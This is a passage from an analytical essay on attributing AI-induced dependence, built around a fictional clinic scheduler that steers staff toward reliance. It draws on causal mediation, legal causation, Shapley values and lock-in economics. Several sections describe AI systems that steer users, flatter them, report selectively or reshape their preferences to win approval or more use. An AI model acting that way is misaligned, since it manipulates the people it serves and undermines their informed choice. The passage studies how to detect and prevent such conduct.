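the reward that would follow from a if Z had developed as it would have under a₀. This is the same kind of mixed quantity as Y(1, M(0)). For the scheduler, designers would calculate the reward for sending a prompt as if receptionists' reliance had stayed where neutral service would have left it. Sending the prompt to win more tasks would then gain the system nothing, but it would still earn reward for filling shifts well.

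The designers have to estimate Z(a₀). They could simulate a default policy they trust, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze the state at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the result with a small experiment. An agent earned 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 by a short one, but a person was standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and earned 10. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and calculated rewards as if the person were still on the path, the agent took the long path and earned 1. When they also made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

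They wanted this flexibility because an agent should be able to respond when circumstances change. A clinic, for example, would want its scheduler to take over the rotas if the only receptionist who could write them left. But the scheduler would also take over if its own earlier conduct had caused the receptionists to forget how to write them, so the objective does not stop it from benefiting from reliance it created by accident.

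Their second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and satisfied users returned more often. At regular intervals, the training process replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that made users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system increase their loyalty. Scoring recommenders with a path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and all three ways of estimating the default worked about equally well.

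Selection matters for a commercial scheduler too. A vendor might train every version with a path-specific objective and then keep whichever version clinics renewed most often. Renewals depend partly on reliance, so choosing versions this way would restore the incentive that the training removed.

*MONA* (2025) reduces incentives differently, by training an agent to consider only the immediate results of each action and an overseer's approval. The paper proves that its agent has a control incentive over the immediate state but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one over all states. This would remove the reward for building up reliance over several months, but it would not help if the overseers approved of prompts because those prompts increased use.

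### Reliance as a side effect

In the recommendation experiment, users' preferences kept drifting after the researchers removed the incentive. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, that is, if influence without that incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that one example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. They suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

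Reliance on AI does not look stable. In the clinic model, most of the growth in dependence happens without any steering, and removing the system's incentive would not prevent that growth. It happens because receptionists practise less when the scheduler writes good rotas, and they have less reason to practise as the rotas improve.

The school mathematics experiment that Yao described supports the same conclusion. Nothing suggests that anyone designed the standard ChatGPT interface to weaken students' skills, but it did, while the tutor that gave hints did not. So reliance may be stable with some products and not with others, and a designer would have to test each one. A proof that a scheduler has no incentive to create dependence would be useful, but it would not support a claim about how much dependence the scheduler will create.

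### What experiments cannot identify

A clinic can't be both steered and not steered at the same time, so to observe Y(1, M(0)), experimenters would have to run a clinic without steering, record how much its managers adopted, return everything to its starting state, and run it again with steering and the recorded level of adoption. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) make the general point that no experiment can produce both the observed evidence and an action that contradicts it.

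When there is a single mediator and no complications, analysts usually fill the gap by assuming cross-world independence. For the clinics, this means that how much a manager would adopt without steering gives no information about how that clinic would fare with steering at any given level of adoption. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show that this assumption can be false even when no experiment on the treatment and the mediator would reveal it. In their hypothetical trial of a drug for river blindness, participants also get access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People who would choose the drug for themselves are more likely to accept the clinic's treatment. Analysts who did not know about the clinic could randomise both participation and the drug, find no sign of a hidden common cause, and still get the direct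 effect wrong.

Over more than one step, even cross-world independence isn't enough to isolate the effect through adoption. Steering in the first year raises the clinics' dependence cost to 3.3 instead of 2.8. That cost carries over into the second year and also influences how much managers adopt. To isolate that effect, the model has to use 3.3 for one of these routes and 2.8 for the other. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their account.

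Suppose, for example, that suspending the scheduler costs a clinic £1 million if it has both lost its booking clerk and extended its contract, and nothing otherwise. Managers extend the contract exactly when the clerk has gone. In a large randomised trial, 60 per cent of clinics lose their clerk with steering and 30 per cent without. The total effect of steering is therefore £300,000 per clinic on average.

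The trial can't show whether the 30 per cent of clinics that would lose their clerk without steering are among the 60 per cent that would lose one with it. If they all are, the effect through the contract decision is £300,000 and the remaining effect is zero. If none of them are, because steering leads those clinics to keep their clerks, the effect through the contract decision is £600,000 and the remaining effect is −£300,000. Every experiment would give the same result in either case, even one that also randomised clerks and contracts.

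Triantafyllou and colleagues (2023) prove that, without further assumptions, an agent-specific effect is not identifiable once the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even with experimental data. Farquhar and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their path-specific effects. They can still train agents, because even an inaccurate estimate of the default removes the incentive as long as the agent can't influence that estimate. But a verifier checking how much dependence a system caused needs an accurate estimate.

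An effect can still be partly divided among its routes. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out the four routes possible with one witness and one mediator. Standard assumptions identify the effect through the route that avoids both, the effect through the mediator alone, and the sum of the effects through the two routes that include the witness, but not each of those two separately. The clinics' first-year steering acts entirely through the cost at the end of that year, so an analyst could estimate its whole effect of 0.405 but not divide it into 0.320 and 0.085 without relying on the model's equations.

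### What a verifier could assume instead

The simplest assumption is that the world model's equations are correct, and the 1.22 was calculated on that assumption. If the clinics are linear, the direct effect is the same whatever level adoption is held at, and an experiment could in principle hold it fixed. But the verifier would be assuming that there is no interaction, which would be false in a clinic where new tasks bring new opportunities to steer.

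Another option is for the verifier to assume monotonicity, which in the clerk example means that steering never leads a clinic to keep a clerk it would otherwise have lost. The effect through the contract is then exactly £300,000. The assumption is plausible for most clinics, although a manager who found the prompts irritating might keep a clerk out of caution. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), a paper on how to choose the most informative trials, lists quantities of this kind as assumptions because no trial can measure them.

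A verifier could also accept a range. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate bounds on counterfactual probabilities that hold for every causal model compatible with the data, even when analysts know the probabilities in the data only to within an interval. This suits a safety proof, which can use the worst case. But the bounds rely on monotonicity and a related stability condition. Without these, they note, the range is often very wide or runs from 0 to 1, and the problem gets worse with each step. For the clerks, the worst case is £600,000, twice the total effect.

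Robins and colleagues prefer to redefine the question so that a future trial can answer it, by asking whether the treatment has components that act by different routes. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of a cigarette harms it only in other ways, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could measure the harm from those other routes without intervening directly on blood pressure, the mediator. A vendor could similarly test a scheduler that prompts receptionists but sends nothing to managers. This would separate the effects of the messages to the two groups, but not the two consequences of a receptionist's lost skill, since managers would still notice that nobody could write a rota.

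The guarantee should state the verifier's assumptions separately from the claims that data could refute. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) provides a way to do this. It puts the effects of interventions, which are typically testable, in one part of a model and the choice of counterfactuals, which is untestable, in another. A regulator could then fix the choice of counterfactuals in advance, as with the definition of neutral service, so that a vendor could not choose whichever version attributed most of the dependence to its customers' decisions.

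A regulator could also hold the system responsible for the whole 1.355 instead of splitting it. An experiment can measure this total by comparing clinics with and without steering, and it needs no cross-world assumption. But the total includes the 0.135 that managers chose to add, so this approach is fair only if their free choice does not relieve the system of responsibility.

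## Voluntary choices and shared causes

The managers chose the extra adoption that accounts for £135,000 of the steering's effect. Many people would attribute that part of the cost to them, and a vendor would welcome that view.

### The argument from free choice

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The managers' decisions to extend the system were free, deliberate and informed.
2. When such a decision comes between an earlier act and a result, the result is not the earlier actor's doing.
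3. The £135,000 arose only through those decisions.

The £135,000 is therefore not attributable to the system. The same reasoning might apply to the other £1.22 million, since receptionists chose to accept the system's prompts.

The third premise is a claim about path-specific effects and rests on the untestable assumptions described in the previous section. The second is a principle about responsibility, and its best-known defence is a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They accept that the earlier act may pass the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. But nearly every event has many but-for causes. When a house burns down, for example, the oxygen in the air is one of them. Hart and Honoré argue that people single out "the" cause by looking for something abnormal or for a voluntary human act.

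Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, discusses an example from Hart and Honoré. A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are about to die out, B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that B's act replaces A's as the cause, but that people would still trace the fire to A if a light breeze had revived the flames. Critics objected that they relied on their own sense of ordinary English. Psychologists have since tested the example, and participants gave more causal weight to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind.

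The strongest form of the argument accepts that steering influences managers. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who built on Hart and Honoré's work, conceded that science can study human behaviour as the product of causes. But according to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), he held that the last person to make a free and informed decision is responsible for the result. Britain's House of Lords took this view in Kennedy, a case about a man who supplied heroin to an adult who injected it and died. A later judgment on the National Archives website quotes the Lords on when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." A manager who spends three weeks comparing quotes can surely make a free decision if someone craving heroin can.

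However, Hart and Honoré's principle requires the second person both to act freely and to intend to exploit the situation that the first created. In the forest example, B wants a fire. Managers want cheaper rotas, but few of them want a higher cost of suspension, and many never think about it.

Courts also sometimes hold both people responsible. *Novus Actus and Beyond* cites a case in which a police officer fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The shot was voluntary enough to make the police liable for negligence, but the suspect was still responsible for the death. So even if the managers are responsible for extending the contract, the system may be responsible too.

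Summers adds that Hart and Honoré's theory is best read as explaining how judges reason, not as showing that they should reason that way. A regulator who wanted to write the principle into a safety specification would need a separate justification, such as the clinics' right to run their own affairs.

### Foreseeable, uninformed and pressured decisions

Hart and Honoré thought that a voluntary act could displace an earlier cause even if anyone could have predicted the act. The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed, arguing that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it breaks the connection with whatever prompted it. He also thought the strength of the prompt mattered. If a slight nudge is enough, the person's character explains most of the reaction, but if the prompt would have moved almost anyone, it explains much of the reaction.

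*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to Wallace, an English case in which a woman threw acid over a former partner. He lived in constant pain and, after doctors ruled out any improvement, chose lawful euthanasia in Belgium. His decision was informed and carefully considered, but nearly all his reasons for it came from the attack. The article concludes that she remained causally responsible for his death. But the trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer. The Court of Appeal sent the question of foreseeability to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

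Foreseeability alone would make the system responsible for too much, since any vendor can foresee that a good, cheap product will sell. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, draws a more useful distinction. It suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they give them an opportunity to do. A scheduler that offers to take over the telephone line creates an opportunity. If its steering has left a clinic with nobody who can write a rota, it has also given the manager a strong reason to renew.

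Withheld information weakens the argument in a different way, because the decision is no longer fully informed. But it is hard to decide which facts matter. In Field, another English case, a man who wanted his companion dead encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim knew he was drinking whisky but did not know the man's motive. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction and compared the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the false promise makes the swim more dangerous, whereas the killer's motive did not make the whisky more dangerous. The paper would instead base the conviction on the killer's long campaign to undermine the victim's trust in his own mind.

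The swimmer example fits a clinic better. A manager who doesn't know that the scheduler stores records in a format no rival can read is taking a bigger risk than she thinks. The vendor's hope of making clinics dependent does not itself change the product she is buying. A specification could therefore require the vendor to disclose what leaving would cost, including the effects of any steering so far. But sometimes the vendor doesn't know the cost either. The premise about informed choice then fails even though nobody has withheld information or otherwise behaved badly.

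The principle does not cover children, since Williams limited it to people of responsible years and sound mind. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of young offenders who vandalised yachts while in the care of a government department. Their conduct was predictable, and it did not break the chain of causation between the department's negligence and the damage. With AI in schools, the person who chooses is often not the person who becomes dependent. A head teacher may make a free and informed decision to buy a tutoring system, but that does not mean the pupils have consented to losing practice in mathematics.

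A firm that adopts a system because its rivals have is harder to classify. Williams's principle makes an exception for people acting under pressure, but only if the pressure results from the first actor's conduct. Suppose a clinic's manager dislikes the scheduler but will lose patients to cheaper rivals unless she buys it. The pressure comes from the rivals, so her decision still counts as free under the principle, although she had little choice. If steering helped the rivals cut their costs sooner, part of the pressure comes from the system. Two managers in the same position, with the same thoughts, could therefore get different verdicts because of events in other clinics.

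The argument is strongest for a well-informed adult who had good alternatives and whom the system had not steered. But a vendor has little need for it in that case, because a comparison with neutral service already excludes the growth that clinics would have chosen anyway. The dispute is about the extra £135,000, where the claim that managers acted independently is weakest.

### Consent from influenced preferences

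Flattery need not involve false information or pressure. An AI scheduler might truthfully tell a manager that she has handed over more rotas than any other manager in the region, and add that this shows vision. She may enjoy the praise and hand over more. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that training a language model on people's ratings may lead it to seek approval by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information. Over time, such behaviour can change what people want as well as what they do.

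They model this by letting the way a person judges outcomes change. The symbol θ stands for everything that affects those judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system influences someone if the possible histories of θ have different probabilities than they would under an inaction policy. This applies the same inaction baseline to a person's mind instead of a dependence cost.

In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes them, so he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he wants the later ones and rates each at +100. The sum of his ratings becomes positive at the third exposure. If the system's goal is to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, its best plan over any period of three or more steps is therefore to convert him.

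A manager's consent could be shaped in the same way. Suppose she at first insists that two receptionists always be able to write rotas by hand. For a year the scheduler praises each handover and reports every mistake in the manual rotas but few of its own. She comes to see manual rotas as a waste of money and gives them up, knowing how disruptive it would then be to suspend the scheduler. Her decision looks free, deliberate and informed when she makes it, but the scheduler helped form the preferences behind it.

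Whether her consent counts depends on which of her preferences should decide. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system and find serious flaws in each. If her current preferences decide, the system gains by changing them. If only her final preferences decide, the system has even more freedom to change them, because her earlier objections are ignored. If her initial preferences decide, she can never legitimately change her mind. Using the preferences she would have had without the system, which resembles the "natural shift" in the recommender research, gives up the chance for the system to help her reach better views.

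Their most cautious proposal, unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if the original person and every version of them that the system could bring about would judge it at least as good as inaction. Adapted to consent, the test would let the manager's decision relieve the system of responsibility only if she would also have made it with her earlier preferences. This would exclude consent won through the scheduler's selective reports, but also much consent won through honest persuasion. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes the original test is doing nothing.

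Carroll and colleagues also find that changing the story can change people's intuitions about an example even when the mathematics stays the same. If the scheduler's reports had been complete, and had shown that manual rotas always gave part-time staff the worst shifts, most people would say the manager had learned something. In both cases, a world model can record that the system changed her preferences but can't determine whether the change was legitimate, so the specification has to include rules about acceptable influence, such as a ban on selective reporting.

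### Two vendors, each sufficient alone

Attribution is also difficult when several causes act together. Suppose two vendors, Alpha and Beta, sell schedulers to the same group of clinics, and each system takes over so much work that the clinics no longer need booking staff. Either system alone would have raised the cost of suspending all AI scheduling from 0 to 5, and the two together also raise it to 5.

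Without Alpha's system, the dependence cost would still have been 5, so Alpha did not cause it by the but-for test. The same is true of Beta. Under the inaction baseline, the charge for each system is zero, and each vendor could prove that its system added nothing to the cost.

Lawyers know this problem from the case of two hunters who shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) points out that the but-for test would leave the death with no cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed treating the two shots together as the cause, but people who don't know about each other aren't acting together, and a court has to judge each one separately. Hart and Honoré, and later the legal scholar Richard Wright, instead counted an act as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and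 would not have been sufficient without that act. Alpha's system and the clinics' decision to buy it form one such set, and Beta's system belongs to another, so both systems are causes. *Causation in the Law* warns that this test needs reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, and these are scarce for human decisions.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal answer, called actual causation. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses an early version of it. One event is a cause of another if the second depends on the first in some contingency, a version of the situation where the analyst has changed some other variables. The first event must also be enough to bring about the second in that contingency.

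For the clinics, let A be 1 if Alpha's system is in use and 0 if not, and define B the same way for Beta's. The cost is 5 if either A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. If B is set to 0, the cost is 5 with Alpha's system and 0 without it. Alpha's system is therefore an actual cause of the cost, and by the same reasoning so is Beta's.

A later version of the definition, which Beckers and colleagues use in their account of harm, lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Since B was actually 1, changing A alone would not change the cost. Alpha's and Beta's systems together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Under this version, a specification that forbids a system to "cause" dependence would cover neither vendor's system unless it also forbids being part of a cause.

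The model also has to include timing. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both throws count as causes if the model records only who threw, but only Suzy's counts if it also records whose rock hit. If Alpha's system led the clinics to dismiss their booking staff in March, and Beta's would have done so in June, only Alpha's system caused the dismissals.

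To measure how much a cause matters, Chockler and Halpern define its degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In the case of the two vendors, one change is enough (removing the other system), so each has a degree of 1/2. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win it is 1.

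These numbers aren't shares of a total, since the degrees add up to nearly 2 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. They also fall as more causes are added. If ten vendors each sold a system that would have been enough alone, each would have a degree of 1/10. A rule that ignored degrees below 1/5 would excuse all ten, although the clinics would be just as dependent.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what they knew, or ought to have known, before acting. If Alpha thought there was an even chance that Beta was also selling to the clinics, Alpha's blame would be the average of 1 and 1/2, or 0.75. This measure is useful when the vendor could not have known about a risk, but it leaves out intentions and available alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement.

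Ordinary causal judgements also depend on whether someone broke a rule. Summers describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who then has none left. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, but only assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refinement of actual causation that takes such norms into account. On this evidence, a written standard of neutral service would make people more inclined to call steering the cause of dependence, even if the standard didn't change how much dependence the steering produced.

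### Shapley shares

A degree of responsibility concerns whether something happened, such as the cost reaching £5 million, and doesn't divide that sum among the contributors. A total can be divided using the Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide responsibility between a clinician and an AI. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds to the total when contributors are included one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

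In another fictional group of clinics, adoption alone would produce a dependence cost of 2. The system's push alone would produce 0, because the system can't influence staff at clinics that don't use it. Together, adoption and the push produce 6.

| Order | Added by adoption | Added by the push |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | 2 | 4 |
| Push first | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 4 | 2 |

By the but-for test, adoption is responsible for all 6, since the cost would be 0 without it. The push is responsible for 4, since the cost would be 2 without it. These effects add up to 10, more than the whole cost, because 4 of the 6 requires both causes and the test counts it twice. The Shapley value splits that 4 equally, so adoption's share is 4 and the push's is 2, for a total of 6.

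In the earlier case of Alpha and Beta, each system's Shapley share is 2.5, which matches their equal degrees of responsibility. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the clinics use systems from one large vendor and two small ones. The large vendor's system alone would have been enough to make the clinics dependent, while the small vendors' systems would have been enough only together. Each vendor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other change would make its system decisive. Yet the large vendor could have brought about the result in more ways than either small one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection to degrees of responsibility and proposes a measure based on the Shapley value. If the total cost were 6, the large vendor's Shapley share would be 4 and each small vendor's would be 1.

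A Shapley share does not predict what a regulator could achieve. If the regulator stopped the push, the cost would fall by 4, from 6 to 2, although the push's share is only 2. A vendor could therefore prove that its system was responsible for no more than 2, even though withholding the push would have prevented 4. The but-for effect, here 4, is the right number for deciding whether to allow the push.

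The shares also depend on which causes the analyst lists. Suppose the clinics would not have adopted the system without the vendor's low price, and the analyst lists the price separately. Adoption and the price together produce 2, all three causes produce 6, and any other combination produces 0. The shares become 2.33 for adoption, 2.33 for the price and 1.33 for the push. The system's share has fallen by a third, although its conduct is unchanged. But if the vendor is held responsible for both its price and its system, its combined share is 3.67. A regulator would have to fix the list in advance, as with the null action.

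The Shapley value also does not depend on how the causes came to combine. Adoption's share is 4 whether the managers understood the risks or the system hid them. An analyst could weight contributors differently, but would need a theory of responsibility to choose the weights, and that would bring back the dispute about free choice.

Responsibility may not be a fixed total to divide. *Causation in the Law* observes that when one person hires another to commit a murder, the killer's contribution is no smaller because someone else paid for it. Common-law courts usually treat each person who contributed substantially to a harm as fully responsible for it. On that view, the managers and the system could each be fully responsible for any harm that required both of them.

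### The Los Angeles verdict

A recent American trial involved both several causes and a user's own choices. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the jury found negligence by both companies was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

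A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the substantial-factor test is attractive when several processes merge to produce harm, as when pollutants from different factories mix. Critics of the test reply that nobody can judge whether a factor is substantial without some other account of what makes it a cause.

Meta's spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be true, but under this test other causes don't excuse a company unless they make its own contribution insubstantial. The woman's decisions to keep opening the apps did not prevent the verdict either. Since she started using them as a child, little can be inferred from the case about adults who understood what they were choosing.

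The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. These figures add up to 100, so they only divide responsibility between the two companies and don't show whether the companies together caused nearly all of her suffering or just a substantial part of it.

On 9 June, the judge rejected both companies' requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then filed a notice of appeal, and by 15 July YouTube was also appealing, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

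The case concerned the companies' design choices, not the actions of an AI agent, so the jury did not have to separate what a system did from what its developer decided. US law protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. In the clinic example, the equivalent would be a developer's choice, such as a default setting that hands the Saturday rota to the scheduler.

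The substantial-factor test would also be hard to use in a safety proof, because a verifier would need a numerical threshold for "substantial" before the system was deployed. In the original clinic example, steering accounts for about a quarter of the cost, and the part that passed through managers' extra adoption is only about 2 per cent. A jury could call the first substantial and the second insubstantial without setting a threshold.

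## How prices, skills and competition turn choices into dependence

Steering accounts for about a quarter of the clinics' dependence cost at the end of year three. The other £4.168 million would exist without steering, partly because the clinics started out dependent but mostly because they kept adopting more of the system. The example represents all that adoption with one term, h = 1 + 0.1d. Real managers extend a system because it is cheap, because switching to another would be expensive, because staff have forgotten the old method, or because a nearby clinic has it. A world model that merges these reasons may fit past growth well and still fail to predict what happens when one of them changes. How much the system, its developer and its adopters each contribute also differs from one reason to another.

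### Price and quality

Vendors often charge little at first and recover the money later from customers who can't easily leave, which economists call penetration pricing. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the theory, starting with a simple model in which two identical firms sell a product in two periods and can't commit to future prices. Supplying the product costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a customer who changes supplier pays a switching cost s. In the second period, the customer's existing supplier can charge almost c₂ + s, because switching to a rival that charges c₂ would cost the customer c₂ + s in total. Both firms foresee that profit, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-period price to c₁ − s.

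Suppose a supplier spends £10,000 a year providing a clinic with a scheduler, and changing to another scheduler would cost the clinic £4,000. The clinic pays £6,000 in the first year and £14,000 in the second. The £20,000 total is what it would have paid with no switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer warn that this result rarely holds outside the simplest model, and they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

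The developer sets the price. Quality depends on both the developer, which builds the system, and the system, which fills the rotas well or badly. A model that omits price would attribute to the system's quality the adoption that the £4,000 discount caused. In the second year it would understate the clinic's dependence. The clinic now pays £14,000 whether it stays or leaves, so by its own accounts losing this vendor would cost it nothing. The vendor has turned the clinic's dependence into revenue. If the vendor cut its price to £10,000, the measured cost of losing it would rise to £4,000, although nothing inside the clinic had changed.

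### Switching costs

A customer faces a switching cost when changing suppliers means repeating an investment, such as buying equipment, building a working relationship or learning to use the product. Some switching costs are purely psychological. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Shum of breakfast cereal, in which households behaved as if changing brand cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands.

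They also separate learning costs from transactional ones. Learning costs arise only the first time a customer takes up a product, while transactional costs, such as those of returning rented equipment, recur with every switch. The difference matters when a suspension is temporary. A clinic that moved to a rival for a month and then came back would have to learn the rival's product once but transfer its records twice.

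Developers influence switching costs through data formats and compatibility. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatible products too often, because incompatibility tends to favour large firms. Adopters add to switching costs by building their procedures around one product. An AI system can also add to them, for instance by writing its rota notes in a shorthand that no other program can interpret.

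Switching costs can influence a clinic's decision to renew a product, so continued use doesn't prove that the clinic prefers it. Farrell and Klemperer describe evidence that buyers stay with suppliers for such reasons, from a study by Greenstein of US government computer purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy from their existing supplier even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons the supplier might suit them.

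### Network effects

Some products become more useful as more people adopt them. Clinics that share a scheduler can easily pass patients to one another, and other firms write add-ons for a popular scheduler. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how such network effects, together with improvements that come from use, let chance determine which product dominates a market.

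In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable to new customers as more people choose it. Suppose half of the clinics prefer Alpha's scheduler by £2,000 a year, the rest prefer Beta's by the same amount, and each existing user adds £100 a year to a product's value for the next clinic. Once Beta leads by more than 20 clinics, even those that prefer Alpha will buy Beta. Its lead then grows with every sale, and the market is locked in. Alpha could have won just as easily if the clinics had arrived in a different order.

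In Arthur's model, adopters produce the lock-in by themselves, without anyone behaving foolishly or manipulating others. Arthur assumes that no one owns the technologies, so no developer can set a price. Farrell and Klemperer add owners, who compete hardest for early customers because later ones will follow them. The AI system contributes only by influencing who adopts and when, although influencing early adopters can have large consequences.

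Someone using a model without network effects would conclude from Beta's dominance that Beta had the better product, and that a modest subsidy could restore Alpha's share. Arthur found that a small subsidy to the excluded technology has no effect, while a large one can drive out the dominant technology instead. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people may choose whatever they think others will choose.

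Two products can share the market, however, if the gains from extra users level off. Arthur expected this of power generation, where hydroelectricity becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good dam sites.

### Competitive pressure

Competition among customers can increase dependence even when a product doesn't become more useful as more people use it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between checking AI output and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. As a hypothetical example, suppose two rival clinics each earn 3 if both check their AI scheduler's rotas and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, it earns 1 and its faster rival earns 4. Each clinic does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both earn 2 instead of 3.

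Careful users stop checking because they would otherwise fall behind, a result Hila calls delegation lock-in. Hila also revises Arthur's formula for the value of a popular technology. A user's payoff is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a gain from using what others use. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because errors spread and fewer people can spot them, but the other terms can keep people adopting. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises an economic model by Falk and Tsoukalas with a similar conclusion, in which competition leads firms to automate more than is good for the whole economy.

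The adopters contribute most here, since each clinic's decision puts pressure on the others. The system also contributes if its output looks so reliable that checking seems unnecessary, and Hila argues that developers have an incentive to train it to look that way. Someone who modeled one clinic at a time would wrongly conclude that a good warning about the risks would restore checking, because in the example both managers could fully understand the risks and still not check.

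### Loss of alternative suppliers

A clinic's fallback depends on other firms staying in business. Farrell and Klemperer note that once most buyers in a market with network effects have settled on one product, newcomers struggle because they have few users and because buyers expect the leader to stay ahead. Switching costs leave room for small entrants that serve new customers, but they obstruct any entrant that needs to win existing ones. A market could therefore contain several small rivals, none able to take over every clinic's rotas during a suspension.

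People are also an alternative to AI systems. Yang and colleagues describe a firm that saves money by keeping only senior staff, who work with AI. The arrangement fails when those staff retire, because the firm has trained no juniors to replace them. Similarly, if all the clinics in a region stop hiring booking clerks, a clinic that later wants one may find nobody trained to do the job.

Developers add to this loss by making their products incompatible with rivals', but most of it is a side effect of adoption. Each clinic that abandons a smaller vendor leaves everyone else with slightly less to fall back on, though no single departure makes a noticeable difference. A model with a fixed list of alternatives would keep estimating the harm from a suspension as if those vendors and clerks were still available.

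### Skill erosion and imitation in Lambiotte's model

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models skill loss together with people's tendency to copy more successful peers. In the simplest version, a person who works without AI earns s, their own skill, which lies between 0 and 1. A person who uses AI earns b, the benefit of AI-assisted work, whatever their skill. Better or cheaper AI raises b.

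A person's skill s grows at the rate λ(1 − s) while they work without AI and shrinks at the rate λs while they use it. One unit of time is the average interval between the moments when a person reconsiders whether to use AI. By default λ is 0.2, so skills take about five of these intervals to adapt.

When people reconsider, they look at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, they copy the peer with probability

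½ + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff).

With b at 0.6, an expert who sees an AI user switches to AI with probability 0.34, and an AI user who sees an expert gives up AI with probability 0.66. But people can copy only the expert's behaviour, not the skill behind the expert's earnings, so a long-term AI user who gives up AI earns almost nothing at first.

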